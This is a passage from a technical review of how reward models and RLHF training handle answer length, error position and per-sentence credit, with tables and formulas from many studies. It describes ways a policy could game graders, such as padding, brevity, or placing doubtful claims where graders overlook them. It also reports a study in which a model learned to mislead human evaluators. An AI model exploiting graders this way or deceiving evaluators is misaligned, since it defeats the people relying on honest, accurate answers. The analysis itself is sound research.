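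Newer reward models can have the opposite fault. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on grade-school mathematics, where a solution can grow much longer without its result changing. For each problem they had a wrong solution averaging 184 words, a correct one averaging 171 words, and a wordier version of the correct one averaging 477 words. A reward model without length bias would prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often at both lengths. The figures are percentages of problems on which each model did so:

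| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Long correct solution, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five graders, could not tell right from wrong when the solutions were of similar length. Merely making the correct solution wordier raised its apparent accuracy by 34 points, but lowered the accuracy of the other four by between 7.5 and 25 points. Fein and colleagues attribute the four graders' losses to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. The alternative to the long solution was a wrong one, so a reasonable preference for 171 words over 477 does not justify these losses.

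The correction in the last column works inside the reward model. Fein and colleagues averaged the model's final internal state h over long correct solutions and over short ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction p that represents wordiness. They then removed that component before the model computed its score:

h_corrected = h − (p · h) p

The correction narrowed the gap between long and short solutions in all five models. Average accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent, on the varied tasks of RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench.

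A reward model's length bias may vary between tasks. Skywork-Llama-8B gave padded answers lower scores in the mathematics test, but its scores on RewardBench 2 tended to rise with length (a rank correlation of 0.27). The longer answers in RewardBench 2 may have had more content, or length may affect the model's scores differently in different subjects.

### How the score rises with length

Many corrections for length bias assume that each extra word adds the same amount to the score. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They trained reward models on 30,000 human preference pairs, then trained a small network to predict the score from answer length alone. The predicted score rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly.

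If a reward model behaves like this, a policy can gain a lot by lengthening an answer from 30 tokens to 100, but very little by going from 300 to 1,000. The fixed bonus of 0.02 per sentence in the earlier example would be too large for long answers. But most of the answers in the curve's data had fewer than 300 tokens, so the curve provides little information about very long ones. It also shows only a correlation. Nobody lengthened the answers while holding their content fixed, so some of the rise could be a fair reward for more detail.

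The researchers next trained the reward models to keep their scores uncorrelated with the fitted curve. Before this change, the model built on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with human raters on 80.7 percent of pairs in which they preferred the longer answer and 56.9 percent of those in which they preferred the shorter. Afterwards, the figures were 73.6 and 65.7 percent. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1 to 69.8 percent, because the new errors on the first group of pairs roughly offset the errors removed from the second.

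Another correction needs no training at all. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat a score as a sum of two parts:

score = calibrated score + b(length)

To estimate the bias b at a given length, they average the scores of many answers of about that length, giving more weight to those closest to it. If answers of about 300 words averaged 1.2 points and answers of about 100 words averaged 0.7, subtracting the bias would lower a 300-word answer's score by 0.5 points relative to a 100-word answer's.

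They applied this to 33 reward models on RewardBench. Accuracy rose by 3.11 points on average, with changes ranging from a loss of 1.02 points to a gain of 9.22. The average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.293 to 0.023. Correcting for the number of headings, lists and bold phrases in the same way raised accuracy by 1.86 points, which suggests that length is the larger bias but not the only one.

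The calculation assumes that longer answers are, on average, no better than shorter ones. Where they are better, the method subtracts some of the credit they deserve. Huang, Qiu and colleagues allow for this with an adjustable constant that sets how much of the estimated bias to remove, but someone still has to choose its value.

### When length carries information

People often want a long answer. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that more detail usually helps with an open request to explain something "like I'm five", while the question of what gives garlic its spice needs only a direct reply. They conclude that removing the influence of length for every question discards information about what people prefer.

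Their evidence comes from human comparisons of answers to factual questions. An ordinary reward model, two earlier corrections and their own method gave these results, in percent:

| Method | Overall accuracy | Errors on length-sensitive pairs | Errors on length-neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.2 | 19.5 | 64.2 |
| Balanced training data | 59.1 | 44.3 | 37.2 |
| Separate scores for length and quality (ODIN) | 57.9 | 45.1 | 39.1 |
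| Weight of length depends on the question | 63.2 | 30.5 | 46.6 |

Both earlier corrections reduced overall accuracy. Bu and colleagues also score length and quality separately, but they use a third component to weight the length score according to the question. This recovered the lost accuracy and added one point.

The researchers sorted the pairs by the relative lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, although the group names suggest that they sorted by kind of question. Judging from the error rates, about 59 percent of the pairs were in the length-sensitive group. If these are the pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, a rule that always picked the longer answer would be right about 59 percent of the time, making it at least as accurate as both of the earlier corrections.

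Accuracy here means agreement with human raters, so it doesn't show whether the raters were right to prefer longer answers. If length alone swayed them, a reward model that copies their preferences will score well, and correcting it to ignore padding will lower its score.

Correcting a reward model's bias toward length can fix some errors while causing others, as results on the RM-Bench benchmark show. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the benchmark's easy pairs, and the worse answer does in its hard pairs. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) applied the method of Huang, Qiu and colleagues to FsfairX, a reward model that tends to favour longer answers. Accuracy rose from 49.8 to 80.1 percent on hard pairs but fell from 88.4 to 59.6 percent on easy pairs, leaving overall accuracy unchanged at 71.3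 percent. On RewardBench, the same correction raised the model's accuracy from 86.7 to 90.1 percent, so the benefit depends on how often the longer answer in a test is the worse one.

Shinoda and colleagues propose a gentler correction that holds fixed the internal units most closely related to length, formatting and similar features, which make up under 2 percent of the total. It avoided the loss on easy pairs, but accuracy on hard pairs barely changed, at 49.0 percent for FsfairX and 47.6 percent for a second reward model that had started at 45.7 percent. Judged by these accuracies, the correction avoided the trade-off largely because it had little effect.

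### Two things called position bias

In research on graders, position bias usually means that the order of the choices affects the decision. A judge comparing two answers may favour the first, and a reward model may favour option A in a multiple-choice question. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option among the four positions and measured how much accuracy varied. The standard deviation was between 0.8 and 27.7 points, depending on the reward model and the subject. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the other models tended to prefer the first option to the last.

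The position bias that matters for late decline is within-answer bias, where a grader notices or weighs an error differently depending on where it appears in an answer. A judge that compares two answers can also be biased by the order in which it sees them. This order bias can add noise to training, but it has nothing to do with the end of a long answer, and running each comparison in both orders cancels much of it.

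Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, used a needle-in-a-haystack test to check whether graders notice a bad passage in a long answer. They took 100 requests and had Gemini 2.5 write answers of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted a false fact or a piece of harmful text into one copy of an answer, and a similar passage that was true or harmless at the same place in another copy. The grader had to prefer the second copy. Since the copies differed only in the inserted passage, the grader could not identify the better one by its length or general quality.

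The test has 7,200 pairs, and the number of insertions grows with length, at one per 1,000 tokens. The total suggests that each pair contains a single insertion and that the longer answers simply supply more places to test:

2 types of error × 100 requests × (1 + 2 + … + 8) places = 7,200

On this reading, each combination of length, place and type of error has about 100 pairs, enough to show a broad trend but not small differences.

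The position of the error and the length of the answer affected the two graders differently. An earlier version of Skywork-Llama-8B, a sequence classifier of the kind usually used as a reward model, was most accurate when the error came towards the end, and the length of the answer made little difference. GPT-4o, a general model acting as a judge, did better with errors at the beginning or end than with those in the middle, and its accuracy generally fell as answers got longer.

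Huang, He and colleagues suggest that the classifier concentrates on late text because the two texts in a training pair begin with the same request and differ only afterwards, but they did not test this. Another possible reason is that such a model computes its score from its internal state at the last token, where recent text may be easier to use.

The classifier reward model was best at catching late errors, so training on its scores should discourage them more reliably than early ones. This is evidence against the explanation that answers decline late because reward models overlook errors near the end. With GPT-4o as the grader, errors in the middle of a long answer would be the least likely to be penalized.

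Two graders are too few to show what reward models do in general, and neither is recent. GPT-4o also wrote the false facts that it later had to detect. The more serious limitation is that the tests used false facts and harmful phrases, which a grader can often recognise from a single sentence. Someone who reads that all eleven stations on the Orley Valley line have step-free access can see the contradiction only by connecting it with the nine stations mentioned earlier. A classifier that reads the end of an answer closely might still miss such a contradiction.

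The main part of Long-form RewardBench suggests that writing out an analysis helps graders catch some errors in long texts. On mathematical reasoning, where responses averaged about 6,000 tokens, most classifiers were right on about 70 percent of pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 90.2 percent. Huang, He and colleagues attribute the difference to the ability to reason step by step before judging. Such reasoning might also help a grader find more contradictions, but the benchmark measures only whether the grader prefers the response with the correct solution.

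### What human raters overlook

Reward models learn from people's choices, so what people fail to read can also affect what the models learn. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how 300 people read pairs of answers before choosing the more helpful one. The text was blurred until readers moved the mouse over it, so their mouse movements showed roughly which words they looked at and for how long.

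In a study by de Langis and colleagues, readers rarely skipped words at the beginning of an answer but skipped more as it went on. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. The answers averaged only about 140 words. Raters probably skip even more at the end of a 1,000-word answer, although the study did not include very long texts.

Raters who skip the end of an answer are not necessarily careless, because if one answer is clearly worse after two sentences, its ending will rarely change the decision. People who read more agreed with one another no more often than people who read less. But agreement is a poor test of whether skipping matters, because two raters who both stop early can miss the same late error and still agree. The same people did not tend to favour the first or second answer displayed, so raters can neglect the ends of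 answers without being biased by the order in which the answers appear.

Readers who read a whole answer can still miss false statements. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) planted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates in one of two long answers. Human annotators declared a tie 18 percent of the time. When they did choose, they picked the more accurate answer 76.8 percent of the time, so they were right in about 63 percent of all judgments and wrong in about 19 percent.

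These figures give a rough detection rate if we assume that annotators who notice the errors always choose the better answer, and that those who notice nothing either call a tie or guess. Half of the guesses are then right, so the 19 percent of judgments that were wrong are matched by another 19 percent that were right by luck, and about 44 percent came from someone who noticed the errors. In the earlier example, an extra sentence stopped increasing the expected reward once graders noticed 40 percent of contradictions. The 40 percent is invented and the 44 percent concerns factual errors, so the two should not be compared too closely, but human detection could plausibly fall on either side of such a threshold.

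Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied which errors lower people's overall ratings. One group of crowdworkers rated answers from 1 to 5, and another marked whether each answer contained any of ten types of error. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each type lowered the rating. Refusing to answer had the largest effect, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request had much smaller ones. Four types had no measurable effect, but each occurred in fewer than 1 percent of the answers, too few for a useful estimate.

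Self-contradiction was one of the ten error types, but a check casts doubt on the crowdworkers' labels for it. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer that the same model had written for a different request. This swap made the answer irrelevant but no more self-contradictory, yet the crowdworkers marked it as contradictory more often. They seem to have formed a low opinion of the whole answer and then found specific faults in it.

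An answer's tone also affects how graders label it. The researchers had models answer in a confident or a cautious style, then carefully annotated a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for confident answers. Their estimates of self-contradiction did not change significantly with tone.

Raters also report errors that aren't there. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24 percent of crowdworkers passed the attention checks. Experts examined a sample of the passages marked as errors and found no error in slightly more than half. The researchers suspect that workers marked a statement as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in a long source. Such false alarms penalise true statements, which makes it harder for a model to learn from the penalties for real errors.

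Contradictions between distant passages are probably harder to notice than any of these errors, because the reader has to remember the first passage when reading the second. The earlier results suggest this, since readers identified only about a quarter of the planted contradictions in documents and professional writers missed most of the planted errors in stories. Neither result shows how detection changes with distance. An experiment could test this by placing the same two contradictory sentences close together for some readers and far apart for others.

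### What a policy could gain

Each of these weaknesses gives a policy a different way to raise its score. With a grader like DeBERTa, it could pad its answers. With the newer reward models, it could gain by being brief, even if its answers became somewhat less correct. If the graders were hurried people, it would lose least by putting doubtful claims near the end, and with GPT-4o, by putting them in the middle. Contradictions that a grader overlooks don't raise the score, but overlooking them removes a reason for the policy to avoid adding sentences that do.

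Reward models also favor answers that sound certain. In tests by Fein and colleagues, putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer made reward models choose it over a wrong one less often, by an average of 22.6 points. This preference could indirectly encourage contradictions. If a model withdraws an earlier claim that was wrong, a grader that penalizes doubt might score the correction below a confident new statement that contradicts the claim without withdrawing it. None of these studies tested this.

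A policy can learn to exploit a grader's weakness only if its answers to the same request differ in the relevant feature and their scores differ with it. For length, this depends on the correlation between length and score among answers to a single request. Fein and colleagues measured this correlation with 64 answers per request and found that its size averaged only 0.10 across their five reward models. By the formula for GRPO given earlier, a group of eight answers whose lengths have a standard deviation of 200 tokens would produce a pressure of 8 × 0.10 × 200 = 160, compared with 1,600 for a perfect correlation. A weak pressure can still add up over thousands of updates, and the correlation can grow as the policy learns new ways to raise its scores.

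*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes a model that exploited an imperfect reward by learning to persuade human evaluators even when it was wrong. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model was right more often, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, this model's explanations were unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. Training a model to maximise approval can therefore produce quite different writing from training it to maximise correctness.

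Policies do not exploit every weakness in a reward model. The reward model that agreed with Chatbot Arena users on only 24.9 percent of pairs had an obvious length bias, yet when Kim and colleagues trained a policy on its scores, the answers stayed practically the same length. When Bu and colleagues trained a policy on an uncorrected reward model, its answers became about a third longer. The length of each policy's answers before training may explain the difference. If the bonus for length levels off, as in the curve that Zhao and colleagues fitted, a policy that already writes long answers has little to gain from making them longer.

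## Training runs that track how long answers grow

A grader's preference for length matters only if a policy learns to exploit it. To test this, researchers train a policy and compare its answers with those it wrote before training. Because both sets come from the same starting model, this is the most direct test of the claim that reward training makes answers longer than is useful. Length is easy to measure, but it is much harder to establish whether the extra length helped the reader.

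### A reward for length alone

By 2023 several groups had noticed that answers grew during RLHF, but most dismissed it as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause by training small Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences. In WebGPT, people had compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. RLCD consisted of conversations with machine-generated preferences.

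Answers grew in all three settings, and so did their scores from the reward model. To separate the gain due to length from the rest, the researchers sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average score in each bin before and after training. If training had only moved answers into longer bins, the scores within each bin would have stayed the same. They averaged the gains within bins, giving more weight to bins with more answers, and divided by the total gain:

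share of the gain not due to length = average gain within bins / total gain

The share of the improvement in score that did not come from longer answers was 2.0 percent for WebGPT, 27.2 percent for RLCD and 53.4 percent for Stack. On WebGPT, the lengths before and after training barely overlapped, which left few length bins to compare, so the researchers also trained with a stronger KL penalty to keep the lengths closer together. The shares were then 15.1, 19.1 and 56.5 percent. The method doesn't separate padding from useful detail, because an answer that moves into a longer bin may also contain more information.

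Next they replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored the content of an answer:

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

With the target length L set to 156 tokens, as it was for WebGPT, an answer of 156 tokens scores 1 and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens scores 0.5. Language models acting as judges then compared the answers with those of the fine-tuned starting model. As a further check, the researchers had the starting model write eight answers and kept the longest. The table gives average length in tokens and how often the judges preferred each method's answers to the starting model's:

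| Data | Starting model | PPO, reward model | PPO, length formula | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 (58%) | 118 (56%) | 141 (48%) |
| Stack | 203 | 257 (58%) | 252 (59%) | 249 (57%) |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 (63%) | 98 (64%) | 117 (52%) |

A reward for length reproduced nearly all of the measured improvement. Any preference the judges had for long answers can't fully explain this, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight answers was longer than the length-trained policy's answers and did worse. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference. A policy that has to write more without straying far from its usual style can't just repeat itself, so it may learn to be more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, the length-trained policy's win rate fell to 53 percent on WebGPT and 51 percent on RLCD.

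The researchers traced most of the growth to the reward models. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged between 0.55 and 0.72, compared with about 0.10 in the newer reward models that Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested. Changes to PPO reduced the growth but never eliminated it. Balancing the Stack preferences, so that the better answer was longer no more often than it was shorter, did eliminate it. Answers shrank from 203 tokens to 148, and the judges preferred them to those of ordinary PPO 57 percent of the time. Reward training can therefore make answers shorter as well as longer. The same balancing hardly helped on RLCD, where the correlation stayed at 0.62.

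*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to correct the reward model itself. Its reward model produces two scores that add up to the usual one. Training pushes one score to follow length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and the policy learns only from the second. At the same answer length, policies trained this way did better with judges than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. The tests by Bu, Huo and colleagues showed that the correction has a drawback.

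### The same score at half the length

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, provide a more recent and cleaner comparison. They trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO, using prompts from Chatbot Arena and a Skywork reward model. They switched off the models' reasoning mode, so the lengths are those of delivered answers. In a second run, they multiplied each reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer, a method they call group relative reward rescaling (GR³):

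rescaled reward = R × 1 / (1 + α × ℓ / ℓ̄)

Here ℓ is the length of the answer, ℓ̄ is the average length in its group, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Comparing an answer with its own group avoids penalizing the policy for prompts that need long replies.

Multiplying the reward by the factor also matters, because a reward of zero stays at zero and a useless answer gains nothing from being short. Many earlier methods instead subtract a length penalty from the reward, which lets a policy gain by writing very short answers, however bad they are. In the researchers' tests, subtraction quickly shortened answers and lowered their quality at every penalty strength they tried.

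The results for chat were as follows:

| Model | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| with GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| with GRPO and rescaling | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| with GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| with GRPO and rescaling | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

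On Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult user requests graded by a language model, Qwen3-8B's answers doubled in length under ordinary GRPO. With rescaling, their length barely changed and the score was slightly higher. The two runs used the same starting model, prompts, reward model and algorithm, so the difference in length comes from the rescaling. The extra 1,165 tokens were unnecessary by the judge's standard. This is strong evidence for the first of the three claims, at least for this reward model.

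The smaller model's results suggest how a judge's scores can hide the problem. Ordinary GRPO gained 19 points on Arena-Hard-Auto, which doesn't adjust for length here. On AlpacaEval, a similar test that does adjust for length, the same policy lost 6 points. The two tests use different requests, so the contrast doesn't prove that the judge was rewarding length. The 8B model's scores rose on both tests, so some of the improvement was probably real.

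In the chat runs, α was 0.00133, so the penalty reduced the reward of an answer twice its group's average length by only about 0.13 percent compared with one of average length. Li, Lou and colleagues chose the largest α that would almost never give a top-scoring answer of average length a negative advantage. They report that answers grew at first and then shrank, and attribute this to a penalty that grows with the reward.

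The way they compute the reward offers another explanation, which is not in the paper. They subtract a reference answer's raw score from the answer's raw score, then use the function σ to convert the difference to a value between 0 and 1. Raising the difference from 0 to 1 point increases the reward from 0.50 to 0.73, which is far more than the penalty. Raising it from 6 to 7 points increases the reward by only 0.0016, about the same as the penalty for an answer twice as long as average. Once the policy easily beats the reference answers, even a very small penalty can therefore decide which answers GRPO reinforces. GRPO magnifies a slight length bias in the same way, which may be how a modern reward model can double the length of answers.

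### Rankings that adjust for length

If the public rankings of chat models favour long answers, developers have a further reason to train for them. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes, using the Bradley-Terry formula. In a post that LMSYS (2024), the organisation then publishing the ranking, put out in August of that year, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style to this formula. With length alone it becomes

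P(A preferred to B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B))

where β is the strength of each model and γ is the effect of length, both estimated from the votes. Dividing by the total makes the measure relative. A difference of 20 tokens counts for 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and for 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40.

The full version also includes the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. Length had by far the largest effect. With all four in the formula, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Scale's 2025 *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load.

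If better models tend to write more, these adjustments can treat real quality as an effect of length, as Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge. The corrections to reward models have the same problem. The adjusted ranking is a fairer guide to which model users would prefer at equal length, but it doesn't show how long an answer should be.

### Longer reasoning and accuracy

In RL with checkable answers, most of the added text is reasoning, and accuracy shows whether the extra length is useful.

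Responses don't always grow during training. Li, Lou and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics. On MATH-500, ordinary GRPO lengthened its responses from 3,994 tokens to 5,006, while accuracy stayed at 92.1 percent. With rescaling, responses shrank to 1,764 tokens and accuracy rose to 94.0 percent. But on the harder problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, ordinary GRPO shortened responses from 13,213 tokens to 11,079 and raised accuracy from 52.4 to 57.1 percent.

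Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, looked for the answer length at which accuracy is highest. They trained three small models repeatedly, changing only how training penalised length, which gave families of policies with different average lengths. In most families, accuracy rose with length to a peak and then levelled off or fell. Policies trained from Qwen3-4B-Base did best on the 2024 AIME at about 6,600 tokens, with 24.7 percent of answers correct. The policy trained without a length penalty wrote more than 12,000 tokens and got 19.5 percent. Qwen3-1.7B was a partial exception, because its policy without a penalty did about as well as the best of the others.

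The researchers sampled many answers to each problem and found that the most common answer kept getting better with length, even where average accuracy fell. An invented example with two problems and ten answers to each shows how this can happen:

| | Correct on problem 1 | Correct on problem 2 | Average accuracy | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10, with 5 agreeing on a wrong answer | 60% | on 1 of 2 problems |
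| Longer reasoning | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10, with the others all different | 55% | on 2 of 2 problems |

The most common answer from the policy with longer reasoning is right on more problems, but any single attempt is more likely to differ from that answer. These disagreements are between separate answers, so they are not self-contradictions.

The best length also differs from problem to problem. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, estimate it during training from the model's own attempts. They assume that the lengths of all attempts follow a bell curve with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and that the lengths of the correct ones follow another with μ₂ and σ₂. If the correct attempts vary less in length, the chance of being correct is highest at

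best length = (σ₁² μ₂ − σ₂² μ₁) / (σ₁² − σ₂²)

Suppose all attempts average 6,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 2,000, and the correct ones average 5,000 with a standard deviation of 1,500. The estimate is then about 3,700 tokens, shorter than the average correct attempt. Training penalises only correct attempts that are longer than the estimate. This penalty shortened the reasoning by up to 52.6 percent while improving accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that the bell curves are a rough assumption, but the result is consistent with Li, Lou and colleagues' finding that much of the reasoning in these small models is unnecessary.

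### Correct answers found and then lost

Much of the extra length comes after the model has reached its final answer. Researchers can detect this by interrupting the reasoning at intervals and making the model answer immediately. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that five reasoning models produced 41 to 52 percent of their reasoning tokens after first reaching the answer they finally gave. Those tokens are mostly checking and rephrasing. They would reduce accuracy if they led the model to abandon a correct answer.

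*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes as a consistent finding that accuracy rises with the length of reasoning and then falls. Part of the evidence comes from *Does Thinking More always Help*, in which Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made a model continue when it was about to stop. As the average length rose from about 1,100 tokens to 15,980, accuracy fell from 87.3 to 70.3 percent. The experiment shows that extra reasoning can lower accuracy, but a model that chooses its own stopping point might never reason for that long.

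In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of forcing and counted how often answers changed from right to wrong (losses) and from wrong to right (gains). They report that losses outnumber gains from about 7,000 tokens onwards, but their counts can't all be correct. They give 60 losses between 7,000 tokens and the end of the run at 16,000, but 79 between 12,000 and 16,000, which is only part of that period. They also report 55 more losses than gains from 12,000 tokens on, in a test of 60 problems, yet accuracy falls by only 0.9 points. Their reading of individual cases is more useful. In 54 of 80 losses, the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. In one, it had correctly counted 220 arrangements, then decided that it had overcounted and changed the number to 198.

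Estimates of how often this happens without forcing vary widely. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) let the models' reasoning run to its natural end and tested for an answer at every line break. Qwen3 reached the correct answer at some point but ended with a wrong one on 22.1 percent of questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and on 33.3 percent of problems from the 2025 AIME.

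These figures count every correct answer, including lucky ones. GPQA questions have four options, and Qwen3's reasoning contained about 125 line breaks per question, so a model that was wavering would probably hit the right option at some point. Luck explains the AIME figures less well, because an answer there can be any whole number up to 999. Caldarella and colleagues also point out that losses in their image tests were more common on open questions than on multiple-choice ones, the opposite of what guessing would produce. But the open questions may have been harder.

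Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured more carefully how often a model loses a correct answer. In a small reasoning model's responses to MATH-500, they identified 379 points at which the model had reached a correct answer, without looking at how each response ended. They then had the model continue four more times from each point, and 3.6 percent of the continuations ended with a wrong answer. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations ended with the correct answer, so the losses came from a small number of problems.

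The gap between 3.6 percent and 33.3 percent is hard to explain fully. More frequent testing finds more losses. Zhou, Rong and Lin tested one set of 240 responses every 512 tokens and found 5 that had lost a correct answer. Testing every 256 tokens raised the count to 7. Difficulty seems to matter less, because the rate was only 3.8 percent on olympiad problems, fewer than half of which the model solved. They tested only mathematics and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so the results could differ for other subjects and larger models.

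They also explain why accuracy can seem to fall as reasoning gets longer. Researchers often plot accuracy among the responses still running at each length, but easy problems finish first. Suppose that ten responses are running and six hold a correct answer. If four of those six finish, accuracy among the rest drops from 60 to 33 percent, although no answer has changed. The total change therefore has two parts:

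change in accuracy = change within the responses still running + change in which responses are still running

For the small model, accuracy fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Responses that went on reasoning improved by 8.5 points on average, but easy problems dropping out lowered accuracy by 16.8 points. Both effects had the same signs in all six models tested. Between 4,096 and 16,384 tokens, the estimated change in responses that went on reasoning was again positive, but too uncertain to rule out a small loss. The objection that easy problems drop out doesn't apply to Nohara's curves, which compare whole policies over all their answers.

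In another test, Zhou, Rong and Lin inserted a false correction, consisting of a claim of an earlier error and a wrong result, at 90 points in the reasoning where the model had the right answer. The model was right only 32.2 percent of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 93.6 percent of the time when it could continue, almost the same as without the false correction. Models in the older snowballing experiments defended an early mistake, whereas this model usually went back and corrected the inserted one. Counting surplus tokens leaves out this benefit of long reasoning.

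A model that reaches a correct answer in its reasoning and then rejects it usually hasn't contradicted itself, because it has withdrawn the first answer. Sometimes, though, the final answer conflicts with the reasoning, which is a reasoning-answer mismatch. Caldarella and colleagues describe a question about which animal would decline if gulls disappeared. The model first chose krill, which was correct, and then switched to herring, even though it explained that herring would increase. The researchers sorted 4,842 losses by cause, but their category of logical errors combines contradictions with irrelevant detours and unsupported conclusions, so the results don't show how common such mismatches are.

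Researchers did not count contradictions in the delivered answers in any of these training runs. The two versions of Qwen3-8B trained by Li, Lou and colleagues would suit such a count, since they differ in little except the rescaling and one produces about twice as much text as the other. Doubling the length could by itself lead to up to four times as many contradictions per answer, because a longer answer has more pairs of claims that could conflict. A larger increase would suggest that the training had made the model itself less consistent.

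## Experiments that reward parts of an answer separately

When training gives an answer only one score, rewarding a generally good answer about the Orley Valley line reinforces the contradictory word "eleven" along with every other word. Several research groups have tried scoring sentences, phrases or tokens separately, so that training discourages the bad parts and keeps the good ones.

The most direct way to reward parts of an answer separately is to have people mark which passages are good and which are bad. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier projects in which such labels led to better results than a single score, but the labels are expensive. Most newer methods therefore use the reward model or checking program already used in training, or have another language model find the mistakes.

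### Dividing up one score

Attention-based credit, a method from 2024, divides the reward model's score among the tokens in proportion to the attention weights in the model's last layer. This takes little extra computation. But attention weights are never negative, so the method can't penalize any token in an answer with a positive score. In an example from Cao and colleagues, it also gave much of the credit to the final full stop and almost none to important words near the beginning.

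SCAR uses Shapley values instead, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group earns among its members. Here the members are the parts of an answer:

1. Software splits the finished answer into N parts. These are tokens in very short answers, phrases in medium ones and sentences in long ones.
2. It blanks out some of the parts and has the reward model score the rest. The score for a set S of remaining parts is v(S), and an empty answer counts as 0.
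3. For each part i, it averages the change in score from adding that part, over every order in which the parts could be added:

φ_i = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

4. The last token of part i receives α × φ_i as a reward, and the last token of the whole answer also receives (1 − α) × r(x, y). The usual KL penalty stays in place.

The values φ_i always add up to the score of the whole answer. With α = 0 the method is ordinary RLHF, and Cao and colleagues set α to 0.8 or 1. Calculating the φ_i exactly would require scoring every possible set of parts, more than a million sets for 20 parts, so Cao and colleagues use an approximation that groups related parts. The number of scores it needs is roughly proportional to N².

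Shapley values can be negative. In a film review that began "While some scenes were", the words "disturbing to sit through" lowered the score and received negative values, but "moving" received +4.0.

Cao and colleagues trained small models with PPO on three tasks. The table gives the average score from the reward model after training:

| Task | Length limit in tokens | One final score | Score spread evenly | SCAR |
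|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 24 | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 53 | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful replies | 256 | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

SCAR also learned faster per training step. Language models acting as judges chose its summaries over those of ordinary RLHF 61.2 percent of the time and its replies 56.3 percent of the time. Against attention-based credit, the figures were 60.3 and 54.9 percent. However, the extra scoring takes a lot of computing time. On the summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 hours on one graphics processor when each token was scored separately, and 7 hours when each phrase was.

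The answers in these experiments had at most 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, so they provide little information about the ends of long answers.

### Two sentences that clash

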